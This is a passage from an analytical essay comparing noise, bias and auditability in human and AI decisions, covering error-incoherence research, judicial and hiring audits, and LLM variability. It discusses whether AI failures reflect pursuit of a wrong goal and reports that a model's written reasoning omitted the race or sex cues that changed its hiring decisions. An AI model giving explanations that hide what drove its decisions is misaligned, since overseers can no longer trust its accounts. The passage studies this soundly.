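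A second reader can also add false alarms. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch experiment by Quekel with 100 chest X-rays. Independent double reading raised the share of lung cancers detected from 33% to 46%, but the share of cancer-free patients correctly cleared fell from 92% to 87%.

Appeals also have new people review an old decision, usually because the losing side objects. A panel of judges may then disagree openly about the same facts. But appeals are a weak check on noise if the law permits a wide range of sentences, since a fine and a prison term may both be lawful.

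Peer review can reveal patterns that a single case would not. According to Brady, staff at a US Army medical centre classified 1,269 radiology errors that colleagues had discussed at case conferences over eight years. In 42%, the radiologist simply missed a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. Some of the remaining errors involved abnormalities on the first or last image of a scan, where attention may have lapsed. A department can use findings like these to change how its staff search an image.

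Researchers can use noise to learn which decisions do harm. Kahneman and colleagues note that some child-protection managers are much more likely than others to place a child in foster care. Children who happened to get those managers later had higher delinquency and lower earnings, which suggests that the managers were removing some children who would have done better at home. If a program decided every case by the same rule, researchers could not compare decision makers in this way.

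The method works best if a judge or manager who is stricter on average is also stricter in most individual cases. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) reports that Henrik Sigstad tested this assumption on more than 2,900 cases, some from appeal courts, in which several judges voted on the same defendant. The ranking of judges from strictest to most lenient wasn't perfectly consistent across cases, but the method's estimates were still accurate.

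### Mistakes that people share

All of these checks work best when people make different mistakes, as fingerprint examiners often do. In the first round of Ulery's research, no two examiners wrongly matched the same pair of prints, so a second examiner would have caught every false match.

The 72 examiners, however, wrongly excluded about 9% of the matching pairs they compared, deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. If their mistakes had been independent, a second examiner would have repeated a given wrong exclusion about 9% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimated the real figure at 19%. A second examiner would still have caught 81% of these errors, compared with the 70% that the original examiners caught when they looked again months later.

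Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, which tested 156 examiners. No examiner repeated another's false match. Wrong exclusions made up only 4.2% of responses to matching pairs, but other examiners reproduced 15% of these errors, so some pairs evidently mislead many people.

Stereotypes can push people in the same direction too. *Jamal vs James*, in Public Health Post, reports that judges gave harsher sentences to Black defendants with more stereotypically Black names. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public did the same when sentencing fictional Black defendants who differed only in name. A defendant who appealed to a different judge might therefore meet the same prejudice.

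Even people who disagree widely can shift in the same direction. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 immigration judges who had decided cases in every year since 2021. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of applications in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. Changes in policy and in the applicants may explain part of this, so it isn't evidence of error. But an applicant can't count on differences among judges to cancel out a shift they share.

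Two human examiners therefore share some blind spots, though fewer than two copies of a deterministic program, which share all of them.

### Criticisms of the noise literature

Kahneman and colleagues define noise as unwanted variation. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this definition avoids the hard question of which variation is unwanted. The reviewer asks why judges who are more lenient than average should be considered the noisy ones. Brady has a similar concern about radiology, where many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion.

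Sunstein replies in his interview with UChicago News that people shouldn't gain or suffer because of which official they happen to get. He adds that when two doctors disagree, one of them has to be wrong. That is a good answer for a diagnosis, but two different criminal sentences for the same case can both be defensible. It is then unfair for the punishment to depend on which judge the defendant happens to get, even if neither judge has made an error that an auditor could find.

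Another objection is that professionals know things that researchers don't. Many US judges resented the mandatory sentencing guidelines that followed a 1984 law because judges saw the offender and the people who wrote the guidelines did not. Sunstein accepts that a judge may know something an algorithm doesn't, and suggests that algorithms might only advise. But private knowledge can't explain the Polish results, because every candidate had the same file. It also can't easily explain large gaps between the average decisions of judges who receive cases at random, since each should get a similar mix.

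The guidelines also provide some evidence that reducing noise needn't increase discrimination. According to UChicago News, while the guidelines were mandatory, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges did. That gap doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and the gap between Black and white defendants also widened.

Kling found the evidence of noise convincing but thought its authors had neglected decades of work on quality control in manufacturing. That work suggests that it is better to prevent defects early, so a lender might gain more from better data about borrowers than from retraining its underwriters. He also saw a conflict between hiring open-minded people and making them follow strict rules.

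The Michigan reviewer mainly objects that the book treats AI as a list of fixed rules. Machine-learning programs derive their own rules from examples, and training one twice on the same data can produce two different models. A model can also learn the accidental quirks of past human decisions and apply them consistently, which turns noise into bias. The reviewer thinks this contradicts the book's claim that bias and noise contribute independently to error, but the error equation still holds when reducing one component changes the other.

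Sunstein's claim that algorithms eliminate noise also fits a fixed scoring formula better than an LLM, which can answer the same question differently.

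## Are AI errors deterministic?

A fixed scoring formula, like the health-care algorithm that Mullainathan studied, makes deterministic errors. Programs that learn their formulas from data are normally deterministic too once training ends, even if retraining them would produce a different formula. However, an LLM's errors usually aren't deterministic.

Much of the computation inside an LLM is also deterministic. Its answers vary because of how software turns the results of that computation into text, and because the model's input changes.

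### Where an LLM's variation comes from

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows, and the software around it then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Hägele and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with the recommended settings for this choice. The software considered at most the 20 most probable tokens, and a setting called temperature, set to 0.6, shifted the odds further toward the more probable ones. At that temperature, if "approve" starts with a probability of 60% and "refuse" with 40%, the probabilities become 66% and 34%, so the software still picks "refuse" about one time in three.

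The software adds the token to the text, and every later probability depends on it. One different word near the beginning can therefore lead to a different conclusion.

An operator can turn the random choice off by making the software always take the most probable token. The model would then be deterministic if computers did exact arithmetic, but they round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the usual format gets 0.6 if it starts with the last two numbers and 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two. An LLM does a vast number of such sums for each token, and a busy server may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. The differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but that can happen at many places in a long answer. Operators can avoid the problem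 by forcing the server to add in a fixed order, which usually slows it down.

Even a deterministic model may change its answer when its input changes trivially. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs 3,822 short passages, each answering a loaded question about two people, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The models had to say which person the passage singled out, if either. The researchers then put typos in roughly a quarter of the words and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed 10.7% of its verdicts, while Gemma-4-12B, from 2026, changed 1.2%. Both models ran with random sampling turned off, so the typos caused the changes.

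Under the kinds of noise that Ryu and colleagues tried, verdicts of "neither" changed to verdicts against one person up to 120 times as often as the reverse. A website that used such a model to look for prejudice in users' posts would find too much of it, especially in posts with many typos. Checking more posts wouldn't cancel out the error, because random typos shifted the verdicts mostly in one direction. This imbalance was smaller in more robust models. The researchers measured only whether verdicts changed, not which were right.

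People are sensitive to wording too, as Schneier and Sanders point out and pollsters have long known. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people with AI models on a survey question about how much attention people pay to politics. Reversing the order of the answers changed the share of people who chose one answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by half a point or less for models from OpenAI and Alibaba, but by 10.6 points for a Mistral model.

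Variation can build up when an LLM works as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions such as searching and editing files, because each action changes the model's next input. Suppose that two runs of an agent make the same choice 99% of the time at each step if everything before it was the same. The chance that they are still identical after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Runs that diverge may both succeed, but if they fail, they may fail in different places.

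A company that offers a model over the internet can also replace it, or edit the hidden instructions that accompany each question, without changing the name of the service. A customer who asks the same question in March and June may then get different answers even if neither version picks words at random. If the company doesn't announce the change, the customer can't easily tell it from ordinary variation.

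### How much of the error is variation?

Hägele and colleagues set out to measure how much of LLMs' error comes from variation between runs. They used the same error equation as Kahneman, with variance as another name for noise². Statisticians usually estimate a program's bias and variance by training it many times. The researchers instead kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same question. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that variance accounts for:

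error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors in every run, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

In their coding tasks, for example, the researchers had each model attempt each task 30 times and ran its code against a set of pass-or-fail tests. If the code fails a particular test in a fraction *f* of the runs, its average shortfall is *f*, so bias² is *f*². The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *f*(1 − *f*). These add up to *f*, so variance makes up 1 − *f* of the total error.

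| Runs that fail the test, out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

A high error-incoherence score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable. Code that fails the test three times in 30 scores higher than code that fails every time.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias was the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance was the average distance between that average answer and the answers from individual runs. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

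The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repaired real software (SWE-bench), and responded to questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their own goals. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge tests, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and ran each version three times. The variance on those tests therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness in the model's choice of words.

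The researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. Errors were considerably less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

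On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors from run to run than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that making models larger probably won't by itself make their errors consistent.

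Settings that allow a model more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4, but averaging answers worked better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that averaging a batch of answers divided the variance by roughly the batch size, for batches of up to 32, and left the bias unchanged, as the equation predicts. An agent can seldom use this remedy, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

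### Criticisms of the study

Hägele and colleagues concluded from these measurements that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Most of the published criticism concerns this extrapolation.

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, objects to the study's original term, "incoherence". In ordinary English an incoherent agent is a muddled one, but by the study's definition a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would be almost wholly incoherent, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. RobertM saw no reason to be reassured about such a model's goals. He also thought the paper emphasised its results selectively, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Nor did he think results from small models could support predictions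 about superintelligence.

Members of the research team accepted in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Another member apologised for a hastily written blog post about the study and revised it. But he rejected the criticism of the paper itself, arguing that a model whose errors vary is less likely to pursue the same bad goal from one run to the next. He also pointed out that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence.

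One of those two was the experiment with small imitators, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The survey measured what people think of as coherent, so it is little evidence about LLM errors. In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and coherence as inconsistent and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

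Some readers doubted that finding too, and one commenter called it trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and so must produce more variance. But on the coding tests, a model's error-incoherence goes down if it simply fails a test more often, so a rise on longer tasks is evidence about how it fails.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection, about the comparison of long and short runs on the same question. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could plausibly reach any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This matters for predicting how future models will behave, but it matters less to an auditor, who will see more varied failures on long tasks either way.

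Errors that appear in only some runs may still be systematic, with a common cause that an engineer can repair. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that agents often lose track of something they read thousands of words earlier, or act without looking up a fact they could easily have checked. A tester could repeat the forgotten instruction just before the agent acts and see whether the failure disappears. The post offers predictions but no results.

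### Do LLM mistakes follow a pattern?

Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that human mistakes are predictable because they cluster and come with signs of ignorance, while LLM mistakes lack both features. They wrote that an LLM might be as likely to make a calculus error as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A company that has seen a model analyse profits sensibly therefore can't assume that it will always get the basic concept of money right.

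Later models allow a test of this argument. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. The researchers scored 18 models on a single try and on whether they were consistently right across repeated runs and the different versions.

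The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Under the stricter standard they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of that drop is expected, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. But none of the five failed every time on any family of prompts. They could answer each family correctly but didn't do so reliably, so an auditor who ran a prompt once might see a correct answer and miss the problem.

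The gap was much wider for weaker models. Of 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the worst met the strict standard on 18.6% of the families, although all 12 succeeded at least once on 98.5% or more of them.

These results support half of what Schneier and Sanders wrote. Models that can help to prove difficult theorems still make elementary mistakes in places few users would guess. But the mistakes do cluster. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. That percentage partly reflects how many picture questions the exam contains. Kelly and colleagues also kept a prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed its original version, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

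Other evidence also suggests that LLM errors cluster. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, the verdicts that typos turned against somebody were concentrated in passages about religion, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention that some models retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle, and favour familiar place names over obscure ones. LLM mistakes seem to cluster around features such as the form of the input or the length of the task, which people don't usually associate with difficulty. An auditor can discover these patterns by testing, but a user who expects an LLM to have the same weaknesses as a colleague will look for errors in the wrong places.

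Variation between runs can partly make up for the missing signs of ignorance. If a model gives three different answers to the same question in three runs, the user can tell there is a problem, however confident each answer sounds. This doesn't help with self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

### People and LLMs on the same cases

Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Several researchers have compared LLMs directly with judges.

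*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) had 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) sentence offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All the models also came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, which the paper treats as a sign that the models can be more accurate.

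That conclusion depends on using the judges' average as a benchmark, which is reasonable only if the judges have no bias in common. If they all sentence rapists too leniently, a model that copies their average will be too lenient every time and still score well on this test.

Comparing the spread among 123 judges with the spread across repeated runs of one model is fair if a court is considering replacing many judges with one model, but it can't show whether the model is more consistent than any particular judge. The spread among judges includes level and pattern noise, while the model's runs contain only the equivalent of occasion noise.

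*Artificial Societies Benchmark* gives more direct evidence by measuring whether people and models stick to their own answers. On one set of questions about values, people's answers agreed across different wordings about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model called Scout and 100% for eight other models. When asked the same question again, Scout repeated its answer about 93% of the time, more often than people did. But it also gave contradictory responses to personality statements with opposite meanings about 21% of the time, which people did less often.

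*CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people with machines, found that repeated runs of the same model varied much less than different people's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was usually better at predicting the spread of people's answers than at reproducing it over ten runs.

LLMs can be highly repeatable when the task is short and well defined. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social skills, uses an LLM to grade recorded episodes. When the researchers had it grade 273 episodes again, every result matched the first, though with a sample of that size the true rate of changed results could still be about 1%. On individual grading points, the model agreed with the majority of three human graders about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the humans agreed with one another. The researchers needed human graders to find the other 10%, where the model disagreed with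 the majority, because regrading would have revealed almost nothing about those disagreements.

A model can have stable preferences even if its answers vary. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment. Instructing it to behave more like a judge didn't work. The study tested only one case and a model that is now old, but it shows how investigators can find what sways an LLM by changing one fact at a time, even when individual answers are partly random.

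### Replaying a decision

Fixed scoring formulas are deterministic, as are most finished programs that classify or score cases. An LLM is deterministic only if the operator turns off random choice, keeps the same version of the model and controls the order of the server's arithmetic, and even then a typo counts as a new input. Chatbots and agents are not deterministic as people ordinarily use them. Many of their short judgments are still nearly repeatable, but their failures on long tasks often are not.

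An operator can make a random system replayable by keeping the right records. Computers usually generate random choices with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed yields the same choices. Ryu and colleagues used seeds so that anyone could recreate the same typos. To replay an LLM's decision, an investigator needs the seed, the sampling settings, the model version and the complete text the model received, including hidden instructions. For an agent, the log must also contain what each website, file or other program returned. If the server's arithmetic is also repeatable, the investigator can rerun the failure and stop it at any step, as programmers do with repeatable bugs.

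A replay shows what happened but not how likely it was. The investigator also has to try other seeds, because a wrongful refusal that occurs with 1 seed in 100 needs a different response from one that occurs with 95 in 100. Testing the effect of a single detail also takes more runs. With the deterministic machine in the benefits office, the specialist could change the number of employers and learn the effect from one run. If an LLM approves the claim in 60% of runs with one employer and 50% with two, she needs nearly 400 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can do that in an afternoon, but a clerk would not judge the same claim 800 times, and would not be judging it afresh after the first few.

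All of this is possible only if the operator kept the log and the old model is still available. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator has only the recorded answer to work from, much as with a decision a person made last year.

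## How do audits of people and audits of algorithms compare?

Mullainathan bases his claim on two audits. He and the economist Marianne Bertrand had to invent job applicants to test hiring managers, whereas he and his colleagues tested the health algorithm by studying records that a hospital already held.

### Inventing job applicants

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the owners' details, and changed the schools and employers so that a Boston résumé could pass for one from Chicago. They used birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among one race, then asked people in public places to guess the race of a person with each name. They dropped names such as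 Jerome, which was distinctively Black in the birth records but didn't strike many people that way.

Most advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Each résumé listed a phone number with voicemail so the researchers could count callbacks. They sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisers. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

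The study had to be large because most applicants hear nothing whatever their name, and employers' choices among the rest are noisy. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two callback rates, the number of résumés needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (its "power"). With callback rates of 9.65% and 6.45%,

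*n* = 7.85 × (0.0872 + 0.0603) / 0.032² ≈ 1,130

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 2,435 résumés per group, which gave them about a 98% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many résumés.

Mullainathan later compared the work to a covert operation, because the team spent months faxing before it had any data to analyse. The study measured only callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and the study could not cover jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

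### From an average gap to a particular employer

The results for individual advertisements were much less clear than the averages. For 83% of advertisements, the employer called nobody. About 8.4% of employers favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants. Some of the 8.4% were presumably fair employers who favoured the white applicants by chance. An employer who calls back half of all applicants regardless of race will call both white applicants and neither Black applicant one time in 16.

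This is a problem for a regulator, who has to decide which employers to investigate. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) tried to solve it by treating each job as having two callback probabilities, one for white names and one for Black names. The employer discriminates if the two differ. Four applications are too few to measure these probabilities accurately for one job, but the pattern across all the jobs in an experiment shows roughly how common discrimination is. That helps the regulator judge how suspicious a particular result is, because if no employers discriminated, even the most lopsided set of callbacks would be a coincidence.

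Kline and Walters estimated that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 13% of the jobs in the Boston and Chicago study. In a later experiment by other researchers, the estimate was 17%. Among the jobs in that experiment where the employer called both white applicants and neither Black applicant, at least 85% involved discrimination. Employers barely discriminated in most jobs but discriminated heavily in a few.

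They then calculated what a regulator could achieve by sending ten applications to every job. The regulator would wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the fair jobs but would catch only 7–10% of the discriminating ones. Kline and Walters were encouraged because so few of the accusations would be false. But the regulator couldn't catch many more by sending hundreds of applications to each job, because that would overwhelm the employer.

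Large companies are easier to test because they advertise many jobs. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US firms. They chose up to 125 jobs at each firm, all in different counties, and sent eight applications to each job. Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

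By the formula above, a simple comparison would need about 6,500 applications per group to detect an average gap that small, but each firm received at most 1,000 applications in total. Kline and colleagues could still identify some of the firms responsible because the discrimination was concentrated, with the worst fifth of firms accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They used a method that keeps the expected share of false accusations to 5% and concluded that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants, so about 22 of those conclusions should be right.

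Kline and colleagues couldn't tell whether a recruiter, a store manager or a screening program had rejected an applicant, because in each case the applicant got no reply. They found that the racial gap varied little between the outside companies that ran the firms' hiring websites, which suggests that screening software didn't cause the differences between firms. They could have checked this directly if they'd had access to the firms' records.

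### Examining the health algorithm

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a program offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The researchers had that kind of access. They obtained the algorithm's input data, its scores, the quantity it was designed to predict, and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

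The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were in the top 3%. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them. If the scores measured illness equally well for both races, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease than white patients with the same scores.

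This work was a different kind of test from the résumé study, although Mullainathan's description of it, as asking the algorithm what it would do with each patient, makes it sound like a faster version of the same one. The algorithm didn't use race, so an auditor who changed only a patient's recorded race would have got the same score and found no discrimination.

The problem arose because the algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year as a stand-in for illness. Sicker people generally receive more care, but Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore understate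 how ill Black patients were.

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who took spending as the ground truth would have passed the algorithm. Access to its inputs and outputs wasn't enough to find the error, which appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

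The researchers used a simulation to estimate the harm. Starting at the cutoff, they gave the places of healthier white patients who had qualified to sicker Black patients who had narrowly missed, until the next white and Black patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also tested whether the choice of target caused the bias by training new algorithms in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't run an equivalent experiment on hiring managers because they couldn't change what a manager was looking for and observe the same decisions again.

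The hospital's records also allowed a check on its doctors, who made the final enrollment decision for many patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have made it 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the doctors corrected a small part of the problem, but the 0.9-point difference between their choices and random selection could be due to chance.

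### Algorithms as discrimination detectors

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein generalized from this experience in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020). People who build a predictive algorithm have to specify which outcome it predicts, which information it uses and which past cases it learns from, while a manager who hires by intuition never has to specify any of these. An auditor can then examine each choice and rerun the algorithm with a different one. The four thought this could make discrimination easier to detect in algorithms than in people, if the record-keeping rules that Mullainathan wanted were in place.

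In his 2019 talk, Mullainathan gave an example from bail hearings, where New York judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. He and his colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would commit crimes if released. In their simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by about a quarter without changing the size of the jail population, although its decisions were slightly less equal by race than the judges'. The researchers then required it to release the same proportion of each racial group, and the reduction in crime stayed about the same. Both results depend on estimates of what the defendants whom judges had jailed would have done if released. A court could not test a new rule on its judges this way, because it could not ask them to decide thousands of old cases again.

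The argument works best when one measurable outcome captures nearly everything that matters. Mullainathan said that the field's worst failures occur when no single outcome does. He considered bail suitable because judges are legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or, in some states, endanger the public. Parole resembles bail but is a poor use for an algorithm, because the chance of a new crime is only one of many things a parole board must weigh.

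It also applies less well to LLMs. The developers of a general-purpose LLM didn't choose a measure of job performance for it to predict, so an auditor has no such choice to examine. Telling the model to find candidates who would be a "good fit" is hardly more specific than telling a recruiter the same thing. The auditor can still ask the model about thousands of candidates, but that is closer to the résumé study than to the examination of the health algorithm.

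### One measure for people and machines

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that works for both people and algorithms. It draws on the distinction in US law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that harms one group without adequate justification, even if the rule never mentions the group and nobody intended harm. The health algorithm didn't use race, but it had a disparate impact.

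The standard statistical test compares people of different races who are alike in every recorded way, and it can miss disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees, although the diploma had little to do with the work. Comparing only employees with the same education would have hidden much of that effect.

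Jung and colleagues instead use all the available data to estimate each person's risk, meaning the likelihood of the outcome that justifies the decision. They then compare how often members of each group receive the decision at the same level of risk. Finally, they calculate how much errors in the risk estimates could change the result.

They applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk a person they believed had a weapon, so the relevant risk was the chance that the person was carrying one. The results depended heavily on what the analyst adjusted for:

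| Adjustment | Extra frisks of Black pedestrians, compared with white pedestrians | Extra frisks of Hispanic pedestrians, compared with white pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | 14 points |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3–4 points | 3–4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 15 points | about 15 points |

Adjusting for everything hid most of the gap because it treated reasons such as "furtive movements" as legitimate. Officers recorded some of these reasons more often for one race than another, but those reasons were poor predictors of who had a weapon. Adjusting for risk made the gap slightly larger than in the raw figures, because the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely to be armed and less likely to be frisked.

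The main weakness is that nobody knows which of the pedestrians who weren't frisked had weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore deleted two important sections of the officers' reports, measured how much their risk estimates changed, and assumed the true errors might be that large. The gap was still at least 7.5 points for both groups.

Police officers made every decision in this example. The analysis was possible because officers had to fill in the same form after every stop, and because a frisk has a clear result. This weakens the contrast between people and algorithms, since human decisions can be examined statistically in much the same way if an institution keeps good records of them. However, the analysts could not present an officer with the same pedestrian again and change only the pedestrian's race.

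### Audits of LLMs used in hiring

A researcher can do that with an LLM. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the résumé experiment on 14 models, using about 6,000 real job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked the model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, "yes" or "no". The models made more than 670,000 decisions in the race test alone, about eight times the number of applications that Kline and colleagues sent to employers.

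The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as the gap among large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave better went too far. They tested only one model from 2023, though, so their data are weak evidence of how common the earlier pattern was.

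Gao and colleagues turned off random word choice, so a single pair of candidates was usually enough to show that a name had changed a model's decision. One pair could not show that race was the cause, because names differ in more than race and can change a model's decision for no obvious reason. GPT-3.5 favored the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. Showing that race mattered on average still took thousands of pairs.

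*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several other audits, which have had conflicting results about which group the models favour. In one, models gave worse advice to people whose names suggested they were women or belonged to a racial minority. In another, hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the result depended on the wording of the prompt. A third, with more than 750,000 prompts, found that models favoured names associated with white women.

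Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers test the models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial gap in simple tests that instructed models not to discriminate. When they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates and women.

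The gaps appeared and disappeared in ways that would be hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta, three leading models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, and returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's statements about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks suspected were the cause, made little difference.

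Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't expose the problem either. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. LLMs, like people, evidently give explanations that omit what influenced their decisions, so an auditor should rely on the decisions rather than the stated reasons.

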